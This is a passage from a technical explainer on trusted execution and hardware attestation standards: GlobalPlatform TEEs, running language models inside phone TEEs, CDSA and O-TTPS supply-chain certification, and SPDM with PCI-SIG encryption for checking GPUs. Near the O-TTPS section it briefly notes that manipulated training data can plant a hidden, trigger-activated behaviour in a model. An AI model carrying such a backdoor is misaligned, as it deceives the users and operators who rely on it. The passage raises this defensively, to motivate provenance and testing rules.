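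When GlobalPlatform (2012) announced these two documents, it hoped a neutral framework would lower costs by letting different companies' products work together. The chair of the responsible committee was also marketing director of Trusted Logic Mobility, so at least one supplier had a direct interest in the framework's success.

### Two operating systems on one chip

Most phone TEEs rely on TrustZone, a feature of Arm processors. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The processor runs in either a secure or a non-secure state, and software switches between them with a special instruction that calls a small, highly privileged monitor program. In the non-secure state, one hardware controller blocks the processor's access to protected memory and another blocks its access to protected peripherals. The memory controller also restricts which other devices, including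 the graphics chip, can read protected memory.

The phone then runs two operating systems. The "rich" one, such as Android, has many features and accepts apps from almost anywhere. The trusted one is small and runs only code it has authenticated. Trusted applications run on top of it, each with its own memory and storage.

Version 1.2 of GlobalPlatform's *TEE System Architecture*, from November 2018, lets a device's designer give the trusted side free access to the rich side's resources, but the rich side always needs specific permission to use the trusted side's. The trusted side starts first. Code in the chip's permanent memory checks and starts the trusted side's firmware, which can then check the rich side's bootloader. If a check fails, the device typically stops and restarts.

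A separate security chip can also host a TEE, so TrustZone is not required. To qualify as a GlobalPlatform TEE, a product must support the Client API and the Internal Core API (formerly the Internal API) and pass a security evaluation against GlobalPlatform's TEE Protection Profile. GlobalPlatform accepts that a TEE is less secure than a secure element such as a bank card's chip. Attacks that physically break open the chip's package are normally out of scope.

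### A fingerprint payment, step by step

Suppose a customer uses a banking app to pay a shop €40. The ordinary part of the app runs under Android, and a trusted application holds a signing key that the bank recognises. The order of calls below follows the *GlobalPlatform API* documentation for OP-TEE, an open-source TEE.

1. The app connects to the TEE and opens a session with the payment application. The session leads to an instance of that application with its own separate memory.
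2. The app writes "€40 to the shop" into shared memory, which both sides can use. One call can refer to at most four blocks of memory, a limit set in Debian's *tee_client_api.h*.
3. The app invokes a command, in this case "sign this payment". A driver in Android passes it to the monitor, which switches the processor to the secure state, and the trusted operating system delivers the command.
4. The trusted application checks that the command is valid and copies the payment details into its own memory.
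5. It shows the amount and the payee through the trusted user interface. Android software cannot read, change or cover this screen, and an indicator tells the customer that it is genuine.
6. It asks the TEE's fingerprint component to check the customer's finger. The application never deals with the sensor directly.
7. It fetches its signing key from trusted storage. The encrypted key may sit in the phone's ordinary flash memory, but only this TEE on this phone can decrypt it.
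8. It signs the details, writes the signature into shared memory and returns. The app sends the signature to the bank and closes the session.

The copy in step 4 is important because Android can change shared memory at any time. If the trusted application displayed "€40 to the shop" and then read the shared memory again before signing, malware could change the text to "€4,000 to the thief" between the two reads, and the application would sign that. GlobalPlatform warns developers about such changes but leaves them to handle shared memory safely, so a trusted application can follow the standard and still be unsafe.

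Malware that controls Android can also block the call, because a trusted application starts only when something outside it sends a command. It could also delete the encrypted key or restore an old copy of the stored data, but none of these attacks lets it forge a signature. GlobalPlatform requires a minimum level of protection against restoring old copies.

The bank should rely on the key as well as the fingerprint, because any program can send a message that a finger matched, but only the trusted application can sign with its key. GlobalPlatform therefore advises remote parties to accept a user's identification only when it is combined with something that only the trusted application knows.

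### Installing and managing trusted applications

A phone's owner can install an ordinary app from an app store, but a trusted application can be added only if the TEE authorises it. GlobalPlatform released its TEE Management Framework to handle this process in November 2016, after four years of work, according to Trustonic's *How to manage Trusted Application in a TEE*.

The framework organises a TEE into security domains, each of which represents a company with the right to manage certain applications. The domains form a tree, and the owner of a domain can install, update, block or remove the applications below it and create further domains for others. A "root" domain limits this power. For example, a phone maker could create a root domain for a bank. The bank would then control its own payment application, and the phone maker could not interfere with it except in cases such as a factory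 reset.

In 2019 GlobalPlatform added support for the Open Trust Protocol, another way to manage trusted applications. The IETF has a similar design, in which a remote server called a Trusted Application Manager sends instructions to an agent inside the TEE. A broker in the rich operating system relays the messages but does not process them. Pei and colleagues explain that anyone may run such a server, but a device accepts its instructions only if the server's key traces back to one the device already trusts. Phone makers and network carriers often control those trusted keys, so a small company that wants to protect an AI model might be unable to use the TEEs found in almost every phone.

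GlobalPlatform's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) counts 16 billion devices shipped with GlobalPlatform TEEs, and more than 5 billion smartphones that use them for payments, digital identity and biometrics. These are the organisation's own figures, and the larger one counts shipments, so it includes devices since discarded. Neither figure measures how many outside developers can install a trusted application.

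### Why cloud TEEs developed separately

Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA are processor technologies for confidential virtual machines. Intel's SGX instead protects part of a single program, called an enclave. GlobalPlatform's specifications did not suit these server TEEs well.

A phone maker chooses one trusted operating system and allows a limited number of small applications. A cloud customer usually wants to run its own software, perhaps a complete operating system with a database or a model server, without rewriting it for GlobalPlatform's interfaces or asking the hardware maker to approve it. SGX also lacks the central trusted operating system in GlobalPlatform's architecture. Pei and colleagues note that SGX enclaves appear as separate containers in memory, with no manager inside the TEE.

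GlobalPlatform had also deliberately avoided prescribing hardware, and on a server the hardware is the difficult part. The processor has to keep the hypervisor out of a virtual machine's memory while still letting it allocate that memory and schedule the machine, and only processor vendors could build this.

Cloud customers also depend on remote attestation, but GlobalPlatform's 2018 architecture treats it as optional, so a TEE need not report measurements of its trusted operating system. A bank can do without these measurements if it trusts the phone maker and has already placed a key in its own trusted application, but a company renting a server from an unfamiliar provider has no earlier relationship to rely on.

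Software portability depends on the type of TEE. A developer using SGX directly must divide a program into protected and unprotected parts with SGX-specific tools, and the result will not run as a GlobalPlatform trusted application. Confidential virtual machines are much more portable because they run mostly ordinary software, but their attestation reports, certificates and start-up measurements differ between vendors. A model's owner who wants to rent both AMD and Intel servers therefore needs a verifier that supports both, with separate reference values for each.

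GlobalPlatform trusted applications are portable only as source code, and each TEE can have its own tools for building them. A developer who moves an application from OP-TEE to a commercial product such as Trustonic's Kinibi has to recompile it and arrange for the new TEE to accept it, which is still far less work than rewriting it.

### Running an AI model inside a device's TEE

A company that puts its model on customers' phones, much like one that rents a server, has to protect the model on hardware it doesn't control. A TEE could help, but trusted applications were meant to be small. GlobalPlatform requires a compliant TEE to support an application with 65 kilobytes of code and 5 kilobytes of working memory. Real products usually offer far more, but Llama-3-8B, a fairly small language model, needs about 8 gigabytes for its weights even when compressed.

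**Memory.** Phones usually reserve secure memory at startup, and the rich operating system cannot use it afterwards. *Tessera* (2026) gives the example of reserving 2 gigabytes on an 8-gigabyte phone. Borrowing memory only when the model runs avoids this waste but is slow. TrustZone can protect only a few contiguous regions of physical memory, so the phone must first move other programs' data out of the way. *FlexServe* (2026) measured 6.44 seconds to obtain 8 gigabytes this way, compared with 0.56 seconds for an ordinary allocation. According to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026), low-end microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, which is too little for even a compact model.

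**Access to the neural processor.** Many phones have an accelerator called a neural processing unit (NPU). Ordinary apps use it for tasks such as improving photos, so phones normally assign it to the rich side at start-up, and a trusted application has to use the main processor instead. On the development board that Wang and colleagues used, the main processor took 164 seconds to read a prompt of 512 tokens (words or parts of words) with Llama-3-8B. The board's NPU is 12.5 times as fast at this stage, which would cut the time to about 13 seconds. Some systems use the main processor anyway. *TEE-X* (2026) runs vision models on it inside a trusted application, because using the GPU from there could expose the weights.

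The trusted side needs a driver to control the NPU. The Linux driver for this board's NPU, together with the parts of Linux it depends on, has more than 60,000 lines of code, compared with 17,000 for the whole trusted operating system. Moving the driver into the trusted side would make the trusted code more than four times as large, and a mistake anywhere in that code could expose the secrets that the TEE protects.

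AMD's *TEE/Global Platform* (2024) describes a way to use GlobalPlatform's interfaces with the AI Engine, an accelerator in AMD's Versal chips. The accelerator belongs to the trusted side, and its driver runs inside a trusted application. An ordinary Linux program uses a second, client driver to open a session and send commands, much like the banking app. AMD lists portability and isolation between client programs among the benefits. The drawbacks are complexity, maintenance and extra switching time. This arrangement protects the accelerator's privileged settings from ordinary programs, but it does not by itself hide a model, because Linux can read any weights that the client program supplies from Linux.

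Wang and colleagues did design their system, TZ-LLM, to hide the model. It runs the whole language model in a trusted application and handles the difficulties with memory and the NPU as follows.

- **Loading in order.** A language model uses its layers in a fixed sequence. TZ-LLM therefore starts calculating with the first layers while it is still finding memory for the later ones, reading them from storage and decrypting them. Afterwards it releases memory from the end backwards, so that whatever remains is still one unbroken stretch.
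- **Splitting the driver.** Linux keeps the large driver, which handles scheduling and power. The trusted side gets a driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts jobs and receives their results. When a protected job's turn comes, the small driver locks Linux out of the NPU, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. In any other order, a job from Linux could still be running when the secure memory opened.

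Compared with a simple TEE version that had neither improvement, TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first token by 76 to 91 percent and produced later tokens 1 to 23 percent faster. Protection still slowed the system. Compared with an unprotected version that also loaded the model in stages, TZ-LLM took on average 5 to 28 percent longer to produce its first token, depending on the model and test, and generated text 1 to 5 percent more slowly.

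However, the design does not protect against physical attacks, because TrustZone does not encrypt memory. This is a serious gap for a model's owner, because someone else controls the phone. Probing memory chips takes more skill than installing malware, but a thief who succeeds once can share the model with anyone. *Tessera* proposes decrypting weights only inside the NPU's on-chip memory, which would keep the decrypted weights out of the phone's main memory.

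TZ-LLM also needed features that ordinary TEEs lack, including secure memory that can grow and shrink, and support for several threads (parallel streams of work) in one trusted application. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) reports that another system, Smartzone, adds its own on-demand secure memory and multi-threading. GlobalPlatform permits such private extensions, but an application that depends on one vendor's extension will not run on another vendor's TEE. On-device AI could therefore face the same fragmentation that OMTP set out to reduce.

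### Version 1.4, TEE Core 2.0 and attestation for agents

GlobalPlatform published version 1.4 of the Internal Core API in 2026. According to GlobalPlatform, a TEE can now give a trusted application the identity of every program in the chain that led to a call. This is useful in a car, for example, where several operating systems may share one TEE. It could also help a payment application detect that an AI agent, rather than the customer's banking app, had requested a purchase, although these identities could not show whether the customer wanted the purchase.

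The new version also lets a trusted application open a session with another in a remote environment and adds optional algorithms meant to resist quantum computers. The listed changes do not include a standard way to share an NPU or to borrow gigabytes of secure memory.

GlobalPlatform may standardise some of this later. Hayton (2026), in *TEE Use Cases Today and Tomorrow*, lists multi-threading, performance and attestation among the areas of growth for TEEs in cars. Hayton chairs GlobalPlatform's TEE committee, whose priorities include TEE Core 2.0, the next generation of the specifications. The committee also plans a "Micro-TEE" for smaller devices. Hayton calls the existing interfaces "a bit big" for these devices and knows of no commercial product that uses them on the smaller microcontrollers. Arm has given GlobalPlatform its PSA interfaces, which are lighter and suit such chips better.

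The committee is also expanding its work on attestation to cover AI and "agent-based computing". GlobalPlatform expects AI agents to log in and make payments on people's behalf, and has joined a focus group on trust and identity for agents at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. So far it has announced the attestation work as a priority but has not published a specification for it.

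## What did The Open Group contribute?

The Open Group published two standards relevant to trusted execution. The Common Data Security Architecture (CDSA), from 1997, is a design for security software that checks its own parts before using them. The Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard (O-TTPS), from 2013, is a set of rules for companies that make and deliver technology, intended to keep tampered and fake products from reaching customers. Neither standard defines an isolated execution environment like GlobalPlatform's.

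### The Common Data Security Architecture

With CDSA, programmers don't have to build encryption and certificate handling into every application. An application sends its request to a central program, the Common Security Services Manager (CSSM), which passes it to an add-in module. Of the four basic kinds of module, one performs cryptography, one reads and writes certificates, one stores certificates and keys, and one checks whether a certificate is good enough for a particular action. Different companies can supply the modules, so a bank could switch from software encryption to a hardware device without rewriting its applications.

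CDSA began at Intel Architecture Labs. The Open Group (1997) lists Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Motorola, Netscape and Sun among the design's supporters. Less than two years later, Intel, Hewlett-Packard and IBM helped found the alliance that created the TPM. Version 2 of CDSA appeared in November 1999. The Open Group's *Common Security* (2000) is a corrected edition, timed to coincide with Intel's open-source release of its own implementation. Hewlett-Packard based the CDSA software in its OpenVMS operating system on Intel's code.

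A malicious module could steal every key it handled, so CSSM has to check each module before using it. The Open Group's *Common Security* (1997) describes the process:

1. The vendor of CSSM holds a root key and uses it to sign a certificate for each approved module maker. The maker signs a certificate for each module.
2. With the module's key, the maker signs the module's code and a manifest, which is a list of what the module can do. Using one key for both ties the module's identity to its code and its stated abilities.
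3. When somebody installs the module, CSSM checks the certificates and signatures, and completes the installation only if they are valid.
4. When CSSM later attaches the module, it repeats the check, and the module checks CSSM in return.

Programs can also check a module in memory after it has loaded. This catches malware that changes only the running copy, which a check for an infected file before loading would miss.

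Besides serving security, a module maker's signature gave assurance that the product complied with export, import and use restrictions on cryptography. Some applications could carry credentials that exempted them from a class of these controls. The holder of the root key took no responsibility for how a module behaved, so a valid signature did not show that the module was safe.

### What CDSA lacked without a hardware root of trust

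CDSA already had several features found in later standards. It checks code cryptographically before running it, follows certificates back to a root key and has components authenticate each other. Like Secure Boot and unlike measured boot, it rejects bad code instead of recording it for someone else to judge.

The weakness is in CSSM itself, which stores the root public key in its own code and starts its checks with a small routine that verifies its own signature. If malware tries to install a module that copies encryption keys, CSSM will reject the module because no certificate connects it to the root key. But if the malware can modify CSSM, it can replace the root key with its own and change the self-check so that it always passes, and no hardware beneath CSSM would detect the changes.

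The Open Group considered such a change at least as hard as rewriting all of CSSM. This seems optimistic, since an attacker may need to alter only the few instructions that act on the result of a check. Modules can check themselves continually and check each other, which makes the attack more laborious, but the attacker can alter those checks too. The Open Group acknowledged the underlying problem in its specification for the checking library, writing that "cryptography is not useful in establishing a secure kernel", because cryptography assumes that both ends are already secure.

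A TPM could have recorded the altered CSSM so that a remote company could check it. CDSA also doesn't isolate its modules, which share one address space and can read and run each other's code.

The Open Group sorted attackers into three categories: outsiders who attack over a network, malicious software running on the machine, and people who control the machine completely. The last group can replace hardware or monitor the wiring, and The Open Group accepted that nobody can absolutely prevent such attacks, only make them too expensive to be worthwhile. CDSA was designed to resist them up to the point where they required specialised hardware analysis tools. The Open Group considered this adequate for high-value uses only if the user was unlikely to be the attacker.

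That condition does not hold on a rented AI server, where CDSA could protect the operator's software from viruses but not the customer's model from the operator.

### The Open Trusted Technology Provider Standard

A hardware root of trust depends on whoever designs, manufactures and delivers the hardware. O-TTPS covers those steps. The Open Group's *Developing Open Standards and Certification Programs to Help Assure Product Integrity* dates version 1.0 to April 2013 and explains that certification verifies a company's procedures but does not test its products. Early contributors included IBM, Cisco, Microsoft, Huawei, NASA and the US Department of Defense.

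The standard addresses two threats, which ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Open Trusted Technology Provider™ Standard (O-TTPS)* (2023) defines as follows:

- A **maliciously tainted** product comes from the real provider through an authorised channel, but somebody has tampered with it.
- A **counterfeit** product comes from somebody else, or through an unauthorised channel, and the seller presents it as legitimate.

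The definition of a counterfeit is broader than the everyday one. It includes a real GPU sold by an unauthorised dealer who presents the sale as legitimate.

The Open Group's *Open Trusted Technology Provider™ Standard (O-TTPS)* (2023) sets requirements in 22 areas, from design to disposal, and specifies the evidence for each requirement. The table gives one example from each of several stages in a product's life.

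| Stage | What the company must do | Evidence it can offer |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Document what the product has to do | Product requirements document |
| Sourcing | Compare supplied components with their specifications | Component quality reports |
| Build | Scan code for malware | Scan records, up-to-date scanning tools |
| Distribution | Reduce the risk of tampering in transit | Security tape, shipping logs, guards |
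| Support | Know who will patch open-source components | List of components and support contacts |
| Disposal | Stop old parts from reappearing in counterfeits | Wiped drives, disabled circuit boards |

The current edition is version 1.2, from September 2023. ISO and IEC adopted it through their fast track for consortium specifications and published it that November as ISO/IEC 20243:2023. Version 1.2 turned several recommendations into requirements, including background checks on people in sensitive supply-chain jobs and references to security practices in contracts with business partners.

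### How a supplier is assessed

A company first chooses the scope of its certification, which can be one product, a product line, a business unit or the whole organisation. For a large scope, it selects a representative sample of products. It then supplies evidence that the required procedures exist, that it applied them to the sample, or both, depending on the requirement.

The Open Group's *How to Apply for Certification* describes two tiers of certification. In the self-assessed tier, the company judges its own conformance, and The Open Group reviews the application before issuing a certificate. In the third-party tier, The Open Group must first approve the scope and the sample of products. An assessor from its list of recognised firms then examines the evidence for every requirement and every product in the sample, and The Open Group reviews the assessor's report.

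Even third-party assessors look at products only to see whether the company followed its procedures. They check that anti-tampering controls exist and that the company uses them routinely, but they do not have to determine whether the controls work. In principle, a company could pass with security tape that a thief can peel off and replace. Assessors also confirm that training takes place but do not judge how effective it is. For the rule against knowingly using counterfeit components, they ask only for a written policy, because The Open Group accepts that nobody can assess whether a company has complied.

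Certification still has some value despite these limits. Many supply-chain failures start with something mundane, such as a former employee who can still get into a warehouse, and a company that has to document its access controls is more likely to notice the problem. But buyers should treat a certificate as evidence about a company's habits, not about a particular device.

The certification programme is open to applicants. The Open Group set 1 August 2025 as the last date for certification to the previous edition. In July 2024, the *O-TTPS Certification Register* listed 17 third-party certifications and more than 130 self-assessed ones. Many of the certified companies were resellers to the US government. A NASA purchasing programme promotes the certification, and a member of the programme's staff co-chaired the group that produced version 1.2.

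Dell had certified its computers and data-centre equipment under the self-assessment tier, and IBM had done the same for its hardware, software and shared cloud products. NVIDIA, AMD and Intel did not appear in the register, so a buyer could have bought an AI server from a certified company even though the maker of its most valuable chips held no such certificate.

### A genuine accelerator, altered in transit

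Suppose a manufacturer ships a genuine GPU to a data centre through an authorised distributor, but someone in a warehouse replaces the GPU's firmware with a version that leaks whatever the GPU processes. O-TTPS would call this GPU tainted.

If the manufacturer and distributor are certified, the warehouse should have guards, access controls and shipping logs, and the box should have a seal. These may deter the intruder or leave signs of the intrusion. But the assessor never saw this GPU, and the certificate may be up to three years old. A broken seal also helps only if somebody at the data centre looks for it, and the standard sets no requirements for customers.

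Attestation begins when the data centre installs the GPU and a verifier requests evidence from it. If the GPU uses DICE, its certificates reveal the altered firmware and the verifier rejects the GPU, even if the box shows no sign of tampering. The intruder might have more success installing an old official firmware version with a known bug, because its measurement will still match if nobody has removed it from the list of reference values.

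Other kinds of tampering produce different results:

| What somebody does | Supplier assessment | Device attestation |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the firmware in transit | May deter it or expose a broken seal | Detects the wrong measurement |
| Swaps the GPU for a fake | May deter it; security labels may expose the fake | Detects that the manufacturer has not certified the fake's key |
| Attaches a probe that only listens to the wiring | May deter it or expose a broken seal | Usually misses it, because firmware and keys are unchanged |
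| Adds malicious code at the manufacturer, before the firmware is approved | May prevent it through background checks, change tracking and malware scans | Misses it, because the measurement matches the approved version |

The two methods mostly cover each other's gaps. Attestation is much better at finding an altered device, since it examines the device itself and can be repeated. Only supplier assessment addresses malicious code in an approved version, because attestation relies on the manufacturer's reference values being correct.

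The listening probe is the hardest case for both. The standard's malware checks cover software and firmware but not pure hardware, so a buyer who fears a probe has to rely on the packaging or physically inspect the GPU.

### What an AI version would add

None of the standard's 22 areas deals specifically with AI, although AI companies can apply for certification. Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, certified its whole organisation by self-assessment in 2024. An AI version would need to record the provenance (the origin and later history) of accelerators, firmware and models.

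For accelerators, the main improvement would be to connect the delivery records to the device's identity. The manufacturer could record each GPU's public key when it leaves the factory, and each company that handles it could sign for that key. On arrival, the data centre would ask the GPU to sign a nonce. A valid signature would show that the delivered GPU is the one in the records, which a serial number on a label cannot do.

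For firmware, the manufacturer could publish reference values directly from the build process that the assessor examined. O-TTPS already accepts hash comparisons as evidence that a company protects its electronic deliveries. If verifiers used the same hashes, a match would also link the firmware on a device to an assessed build process.

Models need more new rules, and one could require companies to record which base model they started from, who modified it and what data they used, much as O-TTPS requires them to track the lineage of open-source components. CDSA already had a suitable format for such a record, the signed manifest, which The Open Group designed to describe digital objects of any type and hold arbitrary attributes. A manifest is separate from the object it describes, so a server could check an encrypted file of weights without decrypting it.

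A manifest would reveal changes to the weights after signing, but it would not show that the model was safe when somebody signed it. Training on manipulated data can give a model a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs trigger. An ordinary malware scanner would not find this behaviour, because it looks for malicious code and the weights are a file of numbers. An AI version would therefore need rules about who can change the training data and how the developer tests the finished model.

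It would also have to cover data centres. The current ISO/IEC edition excludes the operation and hosting infrastructure of online services, although it can apply to the products those services use. A GPU's manufacturer and distributor could therefore both be certified, while the cloud operator, which keeps the GPU for years and has far more opportunity to tamper with it, has no obligations under the standard for how it runs the data centre.

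## How does DMTF's SPDM protocol let a server check a GPU?

DMTF's Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) lets one component of a server check another and communicate with it securely.

An AI server needs a way to check its GPUs, network cards and storage drives because they have their own processors and firmware. The server's TPM records the software that the main processors start. It may also record a small start-up program that a card supplies to those processors, but not the firmware running inside the card. A GPU with altered firmware could therefore copy the weights of every model it ran without changing the TPM's record.

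In SPDM, a requester sends queries and a responder answers them. The requester is often the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors the server. In *OCP GPU & Accelerator Management Interfaces*, Blocker, Bodner and colleagues describe how the controller checks an accelerator card. It finds the card, uses SPDM to authenticate it and then requests its firmware measurements. It can repeat the check at any time. SPDM does not depend on a particular connection, so the messages can travel over PCI Express (the main connection between processors and cards), slower management wiring or a network.

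### The exchange, message by message

In each step below, the controller sends at least one request and the GPU replies. The steps follow the order in DMTF's *DSP0274 SPDM Specification*.

1. **Version.** The controller asks which versions of SPDM the GPU supports. It always asks in the format of version 1.0, so that any device can understand the question. It should then choose the newest version they share. This request also clears whatever remains from earlier exchanges, including open sessions.
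2. **Capabilities.** The two sides tell each other which optional features they support, how large a message they can accept and how long they need for cryptographic calculations.
3. **Algorithms.** The controller lists the hash functions, signature methods and other algorithms it can use, and the GPU selects a set from the list.
4. **Certificates.** The GPU sends a hash of each certificate chain it holds. If the controller recognises the hash from an earlier check, it can skip the download. Otherwise it fetches the chain and follows it back to a root certificate it trusts. The GPU has up to eight slots for chains. The first normally comes filled, and a server builder or data centre can fill others.
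5. **Challenge.** The controller sends a nonce, and the GPU signs it with the private key that belongs to the last certificate in the chain. A fake GPU could copy the certificates but could not produce this signature. The real GPU adds a nonce of its own, so that nobody can dictate exactly what it signs.
6. **Measurements.** The controller sends another nonce and asks for one measurement or all of them. The GPU returns them with a signature.
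7. **Key exchange.** Each side creates a temporary key pair and sends the public half. By combining its own private half with the other side's public half, each arrives at the same secret, which an eavesdropper cannot work out from the public halves. The GPU signs this exchange too, so the controller can tell whose secret it shares.
8. **Finish.** The controller sends a code calculated from the conversation and the new secret, which confirms that both sides have the same keys. The GPU replies, and the encrypted session begins.

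The GPU can also require the controller to prove its identity by adding a signature in the last step. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) notes that this has been the recommended method of mutual authentication since version 1.2.

A controller that opens a session can skip the challenge, because the GPU's signature in the key exchange also proves that the GPU is genuine. It can then request the measurements inside the session. This is safer than a challenge alone, which shows only that a genuine GPU answered once. Someone with access to the wiring could let the real GPU answer the challenge and then insert their own messages. To do this inside a session, they would need the session keys.

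In *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication*, Alves, Albertini and Simplicio (2023) built a simple virtual device and found that the set-up took only tens of milliseconds.

A device whose data sheet lists "SPDM support" may still be unable to prove its identity or report a measurement, because the standard makes only the first three steps compulsory. Buyers therefore need a profile, a list of the options that a product must include. The profile in version 0.5 of Blocker and colleagues' document requires certificates, challenges and signed measurements. It also requires the accelerator to take fresh measurements for every request, which prevents it from putting a new signature on old measurements. But the profile's list of required commands leaves out the key exchange, so a card could meet the profile without offering encrypted sessions.

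### Why the GPU signs the whole conversation

The first three steps happen before either side has authenticated the other. An attacker with access to the wiring could change the messages sent in these steps, for instance to make the two sides use an old protocol version or a weak algorithm.

SPDM deals with this by having both sides keep a transcript, which is simply all the relevant messages joined together in order. When the GPU signs, it signs a hash of the transcript:

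signature = Sign(GPU's private key, H(message 1 || message 2 || … || last message))

The last message counts only up to the place where the signature goes.

Suppose the controller offers a strong algorithm and a weak one, and the attacker deletes the strong one from the offer. The GPU then selects the weak one. The controller's transcript contains the offer it sent, with both algorithms, but the GPU's contains the offer it received, with only the weak one, so the hashes of the two transcripts differ. When the GPU signs its hash, the controller checks the signature against its own hash, and the check fails.

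To hide the tampering, the attacker would have to change the controller's record of what it sent or sign a different hash with the GPU's private key. Altering the GPU's replies doesn't help, because the transcript includes them too.

The controller detects the tampering only if it requests a signature and checks it. Even then, a signature over the transcript gives no protection if the weak algorithm lets an attacker forge signatures in real time. The controller should therefore offer only algorithms that would be acceptable if selected.

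To save time, a device may store the version, capabilities and algorithms negotiated in an earlier connection. Since SPDM 1.2, the transcript must include the messages that negotiated them even when the device uses the stored values. The signer must also now add a prefix to the data it signs, which helps stop anyone from reusing a signature for an unintended purpose.

### A GPU with one outdated firmware block

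A GPU reports its measurements in numbered blocks. A block can contain a hash or the data itself, such as a version number. In this invented example, the GPU reports five blocks, with the hashes shortened to four characters.

| Block | Contents | GPU reports | Verifier expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start-up code in permanent memory | a41c | a41c |
| 2 | Main firmware | 7be0 | 7be0 |
| 3 | Power-management firmware | **19d2** | c583 |
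| 4 | Security version of the power-management firmware | **6** | 7 or higher |
| 5 | Device mode | Debugging off | Debugging off |

The controller passes the evidence to a verifier, which first checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce. All three are correct, so a genuine GPU produced the report in response to this request. The verifier then compares the blocks with its reference values and finds that the third block doesn't match.

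The verifier cannot determine from the wrong hash alone whether an attacker altered the firmware or the operator forgot to update it. The security version in block 4, a number that the manufacturer raises when it fixes a serious bug, suggests the second explanation. But malicious firmware might report a false number, so the verifier also looks up the hash, 19d2, in a list of old releases. It matches last year's version, which has a known bug, so the GPU is running official but outdated firmware.

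Policy determines what happens next. A cloud operator might keep using the GPU for unimportant work until the next maintenance period. A model's owner would be wise to withhold the decryption key, because an attacker who can exploit the bug may be able to control the GPU after it passes every check.

Once the operator installs the update, the earlier evidence is out of date. If the new firmware takes effect without a restart, the GPU must ignore or reject requests outside a session until the controller starts again from the version request. The controller will have chosen beforehand whether an update should end an open session. If the GPU's keys depend on its firmware, as with DICE, its certificates change too, so the controller has to download the new chain.

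In this example, the verifier could tell which firmware had changed because the manufacturer gave each piece its own block. If the manufacturer had put everything in one block, the verifier could have detected only that something had changed. SPDM carries the measurements but does not supply the reference values, so the verifier also needed a list of old releases to distinguish the forgotten update from an attack.

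### Versions, authorization and the ISO edition

The dates in the table are from the release list in DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*. The specification's change log gives dates between ten days and twelve weeks earlier for each version. The additions come mainly from DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features* (2025).

| Version | Released | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2019 | Device authentication and measurements |
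| 1.1 | August 2020 | Encrypted sessions and mutual authentication |
| 1.2 | December 2021 | Installing certificates, certificates for keys that depend on firmware, splitting large messages, Chinese algorithms |
| 1.3 | June 2023 | Notifications, several keys per device, measurement logs |
| 1.4 | May 2025 | Algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, separate storage for each signing algorithm's certificates |

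With SPDM 1.0, a server could find out what a GPU was running, but the protocol could not protect anything the two sent each other afterwards. Version 1.1 added that protection, so it made the largest difference for confidential computing.

In version 1.3, a controller can subscribe to events, and the GPU then notifies it between checks when a measurement has changed or is about to change. The measurement log works much like the TPM's event log.

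Version 1.4 adds new methods for signatures and key agreement. It can negotiate only one algorithm for each purpose, so a designer can't combine an old method with a new one to make an attacker break both.

From SPDM 1.1 onwards, a device can identify who is making a request, but these versions provide no general way to decide what that requester may do. A GPU might let any authenticated controller read its temperature but let only the data centre's security team replace its certificates. In December 2025 DMTF released the SPDM Authorization specification, which lets a device check whether a requester has permission to use a protected function. DMTF (2025) hopes that its other management standards and its partner organisations will adopt this method rather than invent their own. Devices that use it also need an updated version of SPDM, and DMTF released versions 1.2.4 and 1.3.3 alongside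 it.

Two months later, SPDM became an international standard, ISO/IEC 25706:2026. ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) states that DMTF prepared the text and the joint committee adopted it through the fast track for consortium specifications. According to DMTF, the collection contains SPDM 1.3.1 and three companion documents on encrypted messages and on carrying SPDM over a server's management connections.

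Version 1.3.1 dates from July 2024, so the ISO edition was already out of date when it appeared. It has none of the post-quantum algorithms in version 1.4 and predates the update that Authorization needs. A government that wants either would have to specify SPDM 1.4 in its purchasing contracts, because requiring "ISO/IEC 25706:2026" would not be enough. DMTF's free reference implementation, *libspdm*, already supports 1.4, so the delay is more in the formal standard than in the available software.

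### How PCI-SIG builds on SPDM

So far the management controller has checked the GPU. This suits a data centre checking its own GPUs, but the controller belongs to the operator, so a customer renting the server has no reason to trust it. The customer's confidential virtual machine needs to check the GPU through something the operator doesn't control, and then exchange a lot of data with the GPU safely.

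An SPDM session is a poor way to carry that data. When Alves and colleagues protected the traffic of a virtual hard drive with SPDM, encryption became the bottleneck for long sequential reads and writes, and performance fell by several orders of magnitude. Dedicated encryption hardware in the connection is much faster.

PCI-SIG, the consortium that maintains PCI Express, has specified such hardware under the name Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). The port at each end of a connection encrypts the contents of every packet and adds a code that reveals changes. Counters reveal whether packets have been removed, repeated or reordered. SPDM does the slower work of establishing the identity of the device at the other end, and an SPDM session delivers the matching keys that the ports need. IDE then protects the bulk of the data.

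IDE has two forms. Link IDE protects the connection between two neighbouring ports. If a switch lies between the processor and the GPU, it decrypts and re-encrypts everything, so the customer has to trust it. Selective IDE runs from the processor to the GPU, and any switches in between forward packets without being able to read their contents. Each packet's destination stays unencrypted so that the switches can route it, which means an observer can still learn how much data the GPU receives and when.

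Even when the link to the GPU is encrypted, a confidential virtual machine normally blocks all devices from its private memory, because the untrusted hypervisor controls them. Data for the GPU then has to pass through shared memory, and copying and encrypting it takes time. PCI-SIG's TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) lets a virtual machine give a particular device access to its private memory. The device can be a whole GPU or one of a GPU's hardware partitions.

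A trusted component on the processor's side, the TEE security manager, acts as the SPDM requester on the virtual machine's behalf. The hypervisor may relay the messages but cannot read or change those inside the session. The GPU's interface is always in one of four states:

| State | What it means | Access to private memory |
|---|---|---|
| CONFIG_UNLOCKED | The hypervisor can set up the interface as it likes | No |
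| CONFIG_LOCKED | The GPU has frozen the settings that affect security, and the virtual machine can inspect them | No |
| RUN | The virtual machine has accepted the GPU | Yes |
| ERROR | The GPU has detected something that breaks the protection, such as a forbidden change of settings | No |

A normal assignment runs as follows.

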